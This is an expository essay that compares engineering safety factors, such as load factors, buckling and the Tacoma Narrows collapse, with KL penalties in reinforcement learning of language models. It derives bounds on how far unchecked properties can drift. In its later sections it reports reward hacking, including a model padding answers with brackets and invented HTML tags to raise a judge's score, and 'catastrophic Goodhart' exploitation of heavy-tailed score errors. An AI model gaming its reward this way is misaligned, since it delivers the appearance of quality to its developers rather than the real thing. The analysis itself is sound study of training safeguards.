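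Köhler and colleagues applied the Eurocodes' factors to 810 design cases, covering common materials and combinations of loads. Under the simplest of the three permitted rules for combining loads, the average reliability index was 3.74, close to the target, but individual cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5. Over 50 years, those extremes correspond to one failure in about 120 structures and one in about 300,000. These figures depend on many assumptions, and Köhler and colleagues note that no one has reported an increase in failures in the roughly 20 years that countries have used the codes. The scatter still means that some structures contain far more material than others for no good reason.

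They then chose new load factors to bring every case as close as possible to the target. The factor for permanent loads fell from 1.35 to 1.19, while the single factor of 1.5 for variable loads became 1.94 for wind, 2.35 for snow and 1.60 for people and furniture. The new factors nearly halved the standard deviation of the index, from 0.46 to 0.24, and made the rules only slightly more complicated.

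Vrouwenvelder has an answer to the complaint that engineers lack the statistics for such calculations. In his field, a probability expresses a degree of belief, so engineers can state one with little data and revise it after an inspection. They can then compare the cost of a stronger structure with the expected cost of failure, which a safety factor alone does not allow. But he concedes that current practice leaves human error to quality assurance. Engineers handle overlooked hazards through *robustness* rules, which require that local damage, whatever its cause, should not bring down the whole structure. (This is a different idea from robust optimization.)

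Some engineers looked for a compromise between safety factors and probabilistic methods. *Safety Factors and Probability in Structural Design* (1969) combined an allowable risk with a separate factor for imperfect knowledge. In the 1970s, US Air Force engineers Muller and Schmid expected probabilistic methods to spread but thought aircraft would still need some safety factor.

Today's codes also mix the two approaches. Teichgräber and colleagues explain that code writers usually set the target index at the average reliability of structures built under earlier rules. The target therefore depends on long experience with safety factors. The calculations behind the index typically leave out human error, so it is better for comparing designs than for predicting how many structures will collapse.

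### When a margin covers an unforeseen failure

Extra thickness or strength can protect against a cause of failure that nobody considered, if it also resists that cause. In an example from Hansson's encyclopedia entry, the extra strength of a tree's stem lets the tree withstand a storm even after insects have damaged it.

What the reserve consists of matters too. Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala (2016), in *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints*, analyse a simple model of a square column with width $b$ and length $L$. If the steel begins to yield at stress $\sigma_y$ and has stiffness $E$, the column is crushed at a load of $\sigma_y b^2$ and buckles sideways at a load of $Eb^4/(4L^2)$. An engineer who wants 21% more resistance to crushing has two options:

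| Change | Crushing load | Buckling load |
|---|---|---|
| Steel that is 21% stronger | +21% | no change |
| A column that is 10% wider | +21% | +46% |

Both columns have the same safety factor against crushing. If the engineer had never heard of buckling, only the wider column would have gained any protection against it. The wider column also has more metal to lose to rust.

Zipay and colleagues describe aircraft that survived loads their designers had not planned for. In 1979 a Boeing 727 rolled out of control over Michigan and lost 34,000 feet in 63 seconds, exceeding its airframe's speed limit. It was badly damaged, but the crew landed it and all 89 people on board survived. In 1985 a Boeing 747 went into a dive after its crew became disoriented, subjecting those on board to up to five times normal gravity. The causes were unusual, but their effect was a higher load on the structure,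 which is what the reserve strength was for. That reserve has limits, and in 1966 a Boeing 707 broke up near Mount Fuji when turbulence loaded it far beyond its design limit.

### The Tacoma Narrows Bridge

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940 in a 42-mile-per-hour wind, despite its reserve of strength. Brady reports in *the 30 year failure cycle* that investigators concluded its design had followed the accepted practice of the day. The bridge was unusually slender, with a span 72 times its width, more than twice the ratio of the George Washington Bridge in New York. Its deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the New York bridge.

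A static calculation checks whether a bridge can bear the wind as a steady push. But at Tacoma Narrows, the wind added energy to the deck's own movement, so the swings grew until the structure broke. Stronger steel would have let each part bear a larger force but done little to stop the swings from growing. Stopping them requires more stiffness, weight or damping, and the replacement bridge had trusses to stiffen its deck.

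Earlier suspension bridges often had stiffening against the wind. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied bridges that the wind had destroyed and added trusses and diagonal cables to keep his decks still. These worked so well that later engineers stopped worrying about wind. Henry Petroski, writing in American Scientist (2004), reports that twentieth-century designers considered Roebling's diagonal cables redundant and left them out to make bridges lighter and more elegant. Their calculations showed no loss because they did not check stability in the wind.

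### Other bridges with shrinking reserves

Tacoma Narrows was one of several cases in a 1977 study by Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker, *Structural accidents and their causes*. According to Brady, they examined 143 accidents and identified a series of major bridge failures in which engineers had extended a successful design. Some effect was too small to matter in early examples of the design, but it grew as later bridges became longer or more slender, until it caused a collapse. Sibly and Walker blamed "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour", not a failure to provide the strength that accepted methods required.

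The Dee Bridge in England, which collapsed in 1847, fits this account. It was the longest of its type, with a span of almost 100 feet. Petroski cites a historian's finding that the inspector disliked the design but approved it because so many similar bridges seemed to be working. There were also warnings at Tacoma, since other slender suspension bridges had already begun to move in the wind.

Other cases fit less well. The engineer of the Tay Bridge, which fell in 1879, had allowed for barely a fifth of the wind force that may have struck it, and the head of the inquiry also called it badly built and badly maintained. A selection of famous failures also leaves out the designs that engineers slimmed down without trouble. The failures came about 30 years apart, but Sibly and Walker offered the interval as a point for discussion, not as a serious finding. Based on that pattern, Petroski had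 expected a major failure around 2000, most likely of a cable-stayed bridge, but no completed bridge of that type collapsed.

Two new footbridges, the Millennium Bridge in London and the Passerelle Solferino in Paris, swayed so much that they had to close. Walkers push slightly sideways with each step, and designers had ignored this because it had never mattered. On the Millennium Bridge in 2000, the frequency of these pushes was close to the bridge's natural frequency. Once the deck began to move, people fell into step to keep their balance, which made it move more. The Passerelle Solferino swayed on its opening day even though it had passed a test in which 150 people danced on it to a beat chosen to reveal vibration problems.

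### Optimized structures and small imperfections

Optimization can also make a structure more sensitive to tiny flaws. Engineers call this *imperfection sensitivity*. For thin shells, the term refers to how much imperfections in the shell's shape affect its buckling load (Bushnell, 2011, *Imperfection Sensitivity*).

Kouhia and colleagues use their column to show how it arises. A "naive" optimization minimizes the cost of the steel while keeping the crushing load and the buckling load at least as high as the design load. The cheapest solution makes all three loads equal, which leaves no slack anywhere, as in the server configuration that used up both memory limits.

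A real column is never perfectly straight. In the model, it leans by a small angle $\theta_0$ before loading and by a larger angle $\theta$ under load. If we consider only bending, the load it can hold, as a fraction of the design load, is approximately

$$\lambda(\theta)\approx 1-\frac{\theta_0}{\theta}-a\,\theta^2,$$

where $a$ reflects how quickly the column loses stiffness as the steel yields. This is highest when $\theta^3=\theta_0/(2a)$, which gives

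$$\lambda_{\max}\approx 1-1.89\,a^{1/3}\,\theta_0^{2/3}.$$

The exponent of 2/3 comes from a law that the Dutch engineer Warner Koiter derived in 1945. Under this law, small flaws are disproportionately harmful, because reducing the lean to an eighth reduces the loss only to a quarter.

In the paper's more realistic version, the compression also weakens the column's resistance to bending. Solving both versions for a column 20 times as long as it is wide gives the following maximum loads, as percentages of the design load:

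| Initial lean | Bending only | Bending and compression |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 62% |
| 0.1 mm per metre | 95% | 60% |
| 1 mm per metre | 80% | 55% |

Ignoring how the two effects combine is an even bigger mistake than ignoring the lean. The design passes each check separately, but even a perfectly straight column carries only 62% of its design load. When Kouhia and colleagues made low sensitivity a second objective, the best designs always used the weakest steel allowed, which meant a thicker column.

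Something similar happens in thin metal panels with stiffening ribs. If the whole panel and its individual parts buckle at well-separated loads, the panel remains stable after the first buckling. Optimization tends to bring those loads together, and the two kinds of buckling can then combine to cause a sudden collapse. In *Experiments on interactive buckling in optimized stiffened panels*, Butler, Lillico and colleagues compressed five aluminium panels optimized by a program based on simple buckling theory. The final failure of all five showed significant interaction between kinds of buckling.

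### The price in weight

For aircraft, Zipay and colleagues estimate that lowering the safety factor from 1.5 to 1.4 would reduce structural weight by 4%, and that lowering it to 1.25 would reduce the weight by 10.5%. The estimates come from aluminium aircraft built between 1930 and 1950, whose weight was roughly proportional to the safety factor raised to the power 0.604.

They also offer a simple model of the risk, in which loads are normally distributed and every aircraft has exactly the required strength. If the design limit is three standard deviations out, a factor of 1.5 puts the breaking point at 4.5. The probabilities are then:

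| Factor | Structural weight saved | Chance that a load exceeds the strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | – | 3 in a million |
| 1.4 | 4% | 13 in a million |
| 1.25 | 10.5% | 88 in a million |

The model is only illustrative, and its probabilities depend heavily on the assumed tail of the distribution, but it shows why a modest saving in weight may not justify the added risk of failure.

NASA nevertheless accepts a safety factor of 1.4 for spacecraft, where weight is extremely expensive. It compensated for the smaller reserve by controlling the loads better, for instance by updating the flight software on launch day to suit the wind. Zipay and colleagues would rather save weight by tightening manufacturing tolerances or removing arbitrary allowances that engineers add on top of the factor.

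### Hidden safety

Safety factors do not account for all of a structure's reserve strength. Codes use simple models of loads and strength, and code writers often chose cautious values for them. Teichgräber and colleagues call the resulting extra strength "hidden safety". Nobody measured it, but it was present in the structures whose good record led code writers to keep the existing safety factors. An engineer who switches to a more accurate model without changing the factors will remove this extra strength.

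A better model has smaller errors, so fewer structures turn out much too weak. But it also stops overestimating loads, so the average structure becomes weaker. Teichgräber and colleagues estimated the net effect on safety if engineers replaced the Eurocode's standard wind-load values with wind measurements from the site and wind-tunnel tests. All figures are relative to the standard method.

| Part of the wind model improved | Average required strength | Probability of failure | Required strength after restoring safety |
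|---|---|---|---|
| Wind pressure in the area | 0.80 | 1.08 | 0.81 |
| Effect of terrain and height | 0.84 | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| Effect of the structure's shape | 0.92 | 1.50 | 0.95 |
| Effect of gusts and vibration | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| All four | 0.62 | 4.22 | 0.70 |

With all four improvements, the required strength fell by 38% on average, but failures became more than four times as likely. Multiplying the wind load by an additional factor of 1.20 restored the original level of safety, and the required strength was still 30% lower than it had been originally. Most of the reduction therefore did not make failures more likely, because better information made it possible to put strength where it was needed. The other 8 percentage points came from removing a hidden safety margin.

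The results for wind pressure and terrain show why one correction can't suit every improvement. The standard method overestimates both by about the same amount on average. But its wind maps assign a single value to a whole zone, so they are far too high in some places and too low in others. Measuring at the site removed enough of this scatter to offset nearly all the caution lost by removing the overestimate. The terrain values were less scattered, so improving them brought a smaller gain in accuracy, and failures tripled.

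These numbers depend on estimates of how wrong each model is. Teichgräber and colleagues expect the actual saving in material to be below 30%, partly because a structure must withstand more than wind. The additional factor also restores the probability of failure only for the causes that the calculation covers. A structure with 30% less strength is less able to withstand a bad weld or an unknown failure mechanism, even if its calculated reliability is unchanged.

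## KL penalties toward a base model

A safety factor keeps a structure away from a limit that someone has calculated. A KL penalty keeps a language model close to its base model, so it can preserve habits that nobody has thought to measure. If $r(y)$ is the score of output $y$, training with the penalty maximizes

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

With a score of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, this is the penalized form of RLVR.

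### The best distribution under the penalty

Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms gives

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominators do not sum to 1. Dividing them by their total, $Z=\sum_y\pi_0(y)e^{r(y)/\beta}$, turns them into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

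The first term of $J$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so $J is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$. Ideal training therefore produces the base model with each output's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

Take the bug that the base model fixes with a short patch 80% of the time and a long one 20% of the time. If a scoring program gives long patches 1 and short ones 0, the optimum depends on $\beta$ as follows:

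| β | Share of long patches | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.6% | 0.001 |
| 1 | 40.5% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 64.9% | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 1.61 |

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the base model gives every output a nonzero probability, the optimum does too, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. This is weak prevention because the probability can be very small. At $\beta=0.1$, the short patch still appears, but only about once in 5,500 attempts.

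*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update. The base model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence from the score, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. Without the penalty, the best distribution puts all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs. Korbak and colleagues argue that this would be undesirable even with a perfect score, because people don't want a language model that can produce only one text.

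In their reading, a training run can go wrong either because the target distribution is bad or because training fails to reach it.

### Pass-or-fail scores

If the score is 1 for valid outputs and 0 for the rest, the optimum multiplies the probability of every valid output by the same number, $e^{1/\beta}/Z$. That number cancels when two valid outputs are compared:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}.$$

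This holds for any positive $\beta$. If both patches pass, the 80/20 split does not change. $\beta$ affects only how often the model passes. For a base model that passes 40% of the time, the ideal pass rate is 64% at $\beta=1$ and 99.99% at $\beta=0.1$.

As $\beta$ shrinks, the optimum $\pi^*$ approaches what a simple filter would produce. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never curse. If a filter discards every reply that contains a curse and draws another, the relative odds of the other replies stay the same. Filtering can make an output at most $1/p$ times as likely, where $p$ is the base model's pass rate, and the same limit holds for $\pi^*$. With a 40% pass rate, a flaw that appears in one in a million of the base model's outputs can appear in at most 2.5 in a million.

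An unchecked property can still change on average, because outputs that pass the checks may differ in that property from outputs that fail. In the simplified model of reasoning languages, this effect raised the share of English only from 10% to 14%.

Many rewards for checkable tasks are not purely pass or fail, though. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a reward for correctness plus a third of a point for each of up to three features, such as numbered lists and bullet points. That experiment had no KL penalty, but with the $\beta=0.05$ they used elsewhere, one extra feature would multiply an answer's odds by $e^{6.7}$, or about 790. A small bonus that the designers consider harmless can therefore largely determine the style of the optimal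 policy.

### Why training misses the optimum

The pull toward $\pi^*$ is often very weak. In effect, the penalty subtracts $\beta\ln(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ from the score of each output. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was trained with $\beta=0.001$. At that weight, an output that is 1,000 times as likely as under the base model loses only 0.007 points, while a pass is worth 1. The optimum would still preserve the base model's odds, but random variation in training can easily outweigh such a small correction.

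Limited sampling makes this worse. RLVR trains the model on a small group of sampled answers to each problem. If the model uses a correct approach in 1% of its answers, about 85% of groups of 16 will not contain it. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), citing work by Plyusov and colleagues, notes that correct outputs missing from the sample can lose probability even while the total probability of correct outputs rises. The score does not reverse this loss.

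d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, describe the result as a feedback loop. A solution with a slight early lead appears in more samples, earns more reinforcement and then appears more often still. They built tasks in which the check also identifies which of several correct solutions the model has found, for instance which valid colouring of a graph. Then they trained Qwen2.5-3B with three algorithms on five kinds of task. In 14 of the 15 combinations, correct answers became less varied. In the starkest case, the model had solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterwards.

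The loop is hard to reverse because a rare solution contributes almost nothing to the next update. A penalty estimated from the same samples has the same weakness. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies a model with one old behaviour and one new one. In its theory, minimizing the KL divergence from a target that includes both behaviours preserves the old one. But small batches may contain no examples of the old behaviour, and training can then proceed as if only the new one mattered.

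The direction of the KL divergence also matters. The divergence is averaged over the optimized model's outputs, so the penalty is small when that model stops producing outputs the base model could have produced. If the optimized model drops outputs that account for 99% of the base model's probability and keeps the rest in the same proportions, the divergence is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats. At $\beta=0.001$, the penalty is less than 0.005 points. With the two distributions swapped, the divergence would be infinite.

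Huang and colleagues measured the KL divergence in both directions after 100 steps of training. Raising $\beta$ sharply reduced the divergence in the direction used by the penalty, but reduced it much less in the other direction. The models still produced outputs that the base model was likely to produce, but a narrower range of them.

Divergence from the base model can also stay small when the words that matter most change. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyses training without known answers, in which the model earns a reward for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. The penalty adds up over the words of a response, so changing only the final answer incurs a smaller penalty than changing the reasoning that leads to it. The model therefore incurs the smallest penalty for the same reward by making its answers agree and leaving the reasoning unchanged.

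*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the objective itself and says the penalty can counteract it only with careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, so that the penalty is no longer needed to prevent collapse. For pass-or-fail scores, d'Aliberti and colleagues seem closer to the truth in attributing the loss to the training process, since the reward depends only on whether an output is correct, as *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) notes. Under either explanation, a small positive $\beta$ does not guarantee that the odds will hold.

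### How far averages can move

Measuring the KL divergence between the trained model and the base model gives a limit on how much any unchecked property can have changed. The argument for this limit reuses the derivation of the optimum.

Let $Q(y)$ be any property, such as readability. Put $Q$ in place of the score and any positive number $t$ in place of $\beta$. The derivation shows that no distribution can exceed the maximum, $t\ln Z$, so every $\pi$ satisfies

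$$\mathbb E_\pi[Q]\;\le\; t\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+t\ln\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\bigl[e^{Q/t}\bigr].$$

Suppose that under the base model $Q$ has mean $\mu$ and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. More precisely, suppose that the average of $e^{(Q-\mu)/t}$ is at most $e^{\sigma^2/(2t^2)}$. Then

$$\mathbb E_\pi[Q]-\mu\;\le\; t\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2t}.$$

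The right side is smallest at $t=\sigma/\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where it equals

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}.$$

Applying the same argument to $-Q$ limits how far the property can fall. At 0.02 nats, the mean of any such property can shift by at most 0.2 standard deviations, whatever the score rewards and whether or not anyone has thought of the property. A normally distributed property can reach the limit, since shifting a normal distribution by one standard deviation takes 0.5 nats, and the formula gives a limit of one standard deviation at 0.5 nats.

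The same limit applies to the score. If the score is roughly normal under the base model, a KL divergence of 0.02 nats can raise its average by at most 0.2 standard deviations. Korbak and colleagues mention a 2022 finding by Yuntao Bai and colleagues that reward in RLHF rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, as the limit does. They considered that pattern unexplained. The limit explains it only partly, because it sets a maximum and training could have gained less.

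Over a long response, the total divergence can grow so large that limiting it gives little protection. A divergence of 0.01 nats per word fragment adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 fragments, which allows a shift of 4.5 standard deviations.

A KL penalty can still allow a large divergence from the base model if its coefficient $\beta$ is small. If the trained model does at least as well as the base model on the penalized objective, its divergence is at most the gain in score divided by $\beta$. For a score between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.001$, that allows up to 1,000 nats.

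The limit also does not usefully constrain properties with heavy tails, because even a tiny divergence can allow a huge shift in them. It also applies only to the average over all prompts. An average of 1 nat allows 100 nats on one prompt in every hundred, so a model could behave normally on most tasks and very differently on one kind.

### How common a rare event can become

Some unchecked properties are events, such as a patch that deletes a user's files. Suppose the event has probability $p$ under the base model and $q$ after optimization. Then

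$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\;\ge\; q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

This follows from dividing all outputs into those with the event and those without it. The divergence equals the right side plus $q$ times the divergence within the first group and $1-q$ times the divergence within the second, and neither added term can be negative. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan use the same decomposition to separate a change in how often an old behaviour occurs from a change in the behaviour itself.

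Solving for the largest possible $q$ gives the last two columns of this table. The second column shows the limit on averages for comparison.

| KL divergence (nats) | Largest shift in an average (standard deviations) | One in a hundred can become | One in a million can become |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 2.7% | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 8% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 1.41 | 36% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 3.16 | 100% | 41% |

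Within a KL divergence of 1 nat from the base model, the probability of an event can rise from one in a million to almost one in ten. This is roughly a 100,000-fold increase, but the divergence includes only the logarithm of that ratio, about 11.5, weighted by the event's new probability of about a tenth. Best-of-6 sampling also moves a model about 1 nat, but it cannot make any output more than six times as likely.

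Optimization approaches these worst cases only if nearly all of its divergence from the base model comes from making the event more likely. That would not happen if the event were unrelated to the score, but it can happen when a rare trick produces a falsely high score, because training then favours the trick directly. The inequality is the same for a harmless oddity as for a disaster, and it gives no protection if the base model already causes the disaster often.

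### What the penalty costs

The usual argument for a KL penalty goes back to experiments that Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published in 2022, which used a stronger reward model to stand in for human judgment. As Wang and colleagues describe the result, the reward that training optimized kept rising as the model moved away from its starting point, while the stronger model's rating rose at first and then fell. Keeping the model close to its starting point therefore seemed like a way to stop before that rating fell. But Ackermann and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that the penalty slows training and may not improve the final result.

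In Ackermann and colleagues' own experiments, the results depended heavily on the quality of the check. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one version, a fixed rule compared the model's answer with the correct one. In the other, a small language model scored the answer for correctness. The table shows accuracy on test problems. The penalty used $\beta=0.05$, which they did not tune for this task.

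| | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the rule, the penalty lowered accuracy by 8 points for the smaller model and half a point for the larger one. With the judge, it kept the larger model's accuracy from falling to 1.9%. Without a penalty, training produced outputs with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags, which raised the judge's scores. The larger model's figures are not averages over several runs, as the smaller model's are, but its gap of 54 points is unlikely to be chance.

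Gradient regularization, Ackermann and colleagues' method, did best in all four columns. It penalizes the size of the training gradient, which steers the model toward weights where small changes barely affect the score. This may reduce exploitation of a faulty judge, but the method does not refer to the base model or limit the KL divergence from it, so it gives no general protection to unchecked properties.

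Finding a good $\beta$ can be difficult. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without a penalty. Its accuracy on a set of competition problems peaked and then began to fall, although the training reward kept rising. They resumed training from the most accurate version, using it as the new reference, and tried four values of $\beta$. Values of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 only delayed the decline. A value of 1 prevented it, but the model stopped improving. When they used the original base model as the reference instead, performance deteriorated quickly.

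Adding one correct answer from the reference model to every group of samples did stop the decline. Together with a change to the training objective, this raised accuracy from 37.1% to 43.0%. On the following year's problems, which were not used to choose the best version, accuracy rose from 15.2% to 18.1%. This fits the explanation that a penalty has little effect on solutions that have stopped appearing in the samples, since the added answers put them back.

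The performance lost by preserving variety depends on the task. When d'Aliberti and colleagues tested penalties of different strengths on a 0.5B model, stronger penalties kept more of the base model's different solutions, but the models solved fewer problems on average across three kinds of task. Their alternative saves one example of each distinct correct solution the model finds and rehearses them all equally. It solved more problems than the penalty at the same level of variety. The penalty did better on the Python tasks and one other kind, because the base model was already varied enough there. Rehearsal also needs a check that can tell one solution from another, so it protects a kind of variety that someone has defined in advance.

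### Resetting the reference model

During a long run, the divergence from a fixed reference can grow until the penalty outweighs the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a method called ProRL that periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model being trained. This reduces the penalty to almost nothing, and learning resumes.

If every round of training reached its optimum, resetting would be the same as using a smaller $\beta$. The first round gives $\pi_1\propto\pi_0\,e^{r/\beta}$. The second starts from $\pi_1$ as its reference and multiplies by the same factor again, so after $k$ rounds

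$$\pi_k\;\propto\;\pi_{k-1}\,e^{r/\beta}\;\propto\;\pi_0\,e^{kr/\beta}=\pi_0\,e^{r/(\beta/k)}.$$

Five rounds at $\beta=0.3$ should therefore end where one long round at $\beta=0.06$ does.

Ackermann and colleagues compared these two settings on summarizing Reddit posts. They trained against one reward model and treated a stronger one's scores as the true quality. Where the formula predicts the same result for both settings, the training rewards were similar, but the true quality was significantly higher with resets. No constant $\beta$ matched the resets. A schedule that lowered $\beta$ to $\beta/k$ in round $k$ while keeping the original reference did better than a constant $\beta$, but it didn't match the resets either.

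The algebra does not account for the path of training. Ackermann and colleagues observed that late in each round, after the reward had levelled off, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the model's current outputs. The next round could then start from this better region. Using a smaller $\beta$ with the old reference does nothing to keep the model there.

Resets don't always help. They raised the share of summaries that beat a reference summary from 62% to 78% for one 1B model and from 54% to 70% for a 0.5B model. For a 1.5B model, the share stayed at about 82%. On a set of general instructions, a 3B model did worse with resets (49%) than with an ordinary penalty (53%).

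Resetting the reference model removes much of the protection for unchecked properties. Suppose the score is normally distributed and each round raises its mean by one standard deviation, which takes 0.5 nats. After ten rounds the mean has risen by ten standard deviations, and the model's divergence from the original base model is 50 nats, not the 5 nats you would get by adding up the rounds. A monitor that measured only the divergence from the latest reference would never show more than 0.5 nats.

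With a pass-or-fail score, training that reached the exact optimum would keep the base model's relative probabilities among passing outputs, no matter how many times the reference was reset to the current model. In practice, training is imperfect and the model drifts. Each reset builds that drift into the new reference, and the penalty then discourages undoing it.

### Runs without a penalty

Several well-known projects have dropped the penalty from RLVR. Huang and colleagues report that the training algorithm DAPO omits it. Ackermann and colleagues list the language models GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 as further examples, while Kimi K2 kept the penalty to keep training stable.

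The main reason Ackermann and colleagues give is that developers want the model to move further from its base. A base model that rarely solves hard problems has to change a lot to solve them regularly, and the penalty discourages all change, including improvement. Wang and colleagues make a similar complaint about RLHF. The penalty also takes some extra computation because the reference model has to process every response.

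With an exact check, the accuracy results mostly support this decision. The penalty lowered accuracy on the school problems, and moderate penalties didn't prevent the later decline on competition problems. With a learned judge, the results are evidence against it, because the larger model became almost useless without a penalty.

But the score already measures accuracy, and comparing accuracies can't show whether code became harder to read or a model stopped admitting uncertainty. In plain RLVR, the KL penalty is the only part of the objective that depends on anything besides the check. In the simplified model of reasoning languages, the penalty kept English from displacing the other languages.

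A model may stay somewhat close to its base model even without a KL penalty. *Honesty Is a Race* cites an argument by Shenfeld and colleagues that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning because it keeps the model closer to the base model in KL divergence. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's theory supports part of this argument, since it shows that supervised training on only new examples drives the share of the old behaviour to zero. However, staying close is only a tendency that the training does not enforce.

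Both limits on unchecked properties depend on the divergence a run reaches, whether or not the training included a penalty. Developers who drop the penalty can still measure the divergence from the original base model, over whole responses and separately for different kinds of prompt. A divergence of 0.1 nats gives real protection, but at 30 nats they will have to test the properties they care about one at a time.

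## When staying close to the base model does not protect

The limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ on how far an average can move applies only when extreme values are very rare under the base model. It also limits only the change from the base model, which helps only if the base model behaves well. If either condition fails, a model can have a small KL divergence from the base model and still do badly.

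### Heavy-tailed errors

Suppose the score of an output is its true quality plus an error $X$. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that even a small KL divergence does not limit the average of such an error. For any heavy-tailed distribution, there is another distribution with a mean as high as you like and a KL divergence from the first as small as you like.

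The proof constructs one. It raises the total probability of all values above a threshold $t$ to $c/t$ and rescales the rest to fit. The values above $t$ then contribute at least $c$ to the mean. The KL divergence is at most about

$$\frac ct\,\ln\frac{c/t}{\Pr[X>t]}\;\le\;-\frac ct\,\ln\Pr[X>t].$$

If the tail is exponential, say $e^{-t/s}$, the right side equals $c/s$ for every $t$. If the tail is heavy, $-\ln\Pr[X>t]$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence falls toward zero as $t$ grows, while the contribution to the mean stays at least $c$.

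For example, let the error exceed $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ for every $t$ above 1. Its mean is 1.5 and its standard deviation is 0.87. Each row below raises the mean by about 1,500:

| Errors made more common | Probability before | Probability after | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above ten thousand | $10^{-12}$ | 10% | 2.4 |
| Above one million | $10^{-18}$ | 0.1% | 0.034 |
| Above one billion | $10^{-27}$ | 0.0001% | 0.00005 |

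With normal tails, 0.034 nats could move the mean by at most 0.26 standard deviations. Here it moves the mean by more than 1,700.

Kwa and colleagues show that the result carries over to language models, because the score depends only on the finished text. If true quality is light-tailed, a model can get a very high score with almost no KL divergence while its true quality stays at the base model's level. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The formula for the best distribution under a KL penalty also fails in this case, because the normalizing total $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$ and no best distribution exists.

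"Catastrophic" is a slightly misleading word for the theorem's case. A tiny KL divergence still keeps every light-tailed property near its old average, so people lose only the benefit of optimizing. The result is worse when an unchecked property is heavy-tailed, such as the money lost on a trade or the amount of data that a faulty command deletes, because the theorem then applies directly to the harm.

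Selecting outputs that score above a threshold has the same weakness. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error in the score is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the selected outputs returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises, because very high scores come almost entirely from error. If the error is independent but light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead rises without limit.

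Whether the score's error is independent of quality matters as much as the tails do. In one of their examples, quality is standard normal, and the score is exact except for mediocre outputs, those within one standard deviation of the mean. For those outputs, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. The score is right on average at every level of quality, but a very high score almost always belongs to a mediocre output with a large positive error.

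### How heavy the tails are in practice

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for 16,000 texts that a Llama chat model had written. The distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous.

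Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score too highly. The best one they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but was extremely improbable under the Llama model. Producing it 1% of the time would take about 13 nats of divergence from Llama and raise the average score by only about 0.02. Favouring the higher-scoring ordinary outputs would raise the average far more for the same divergence.

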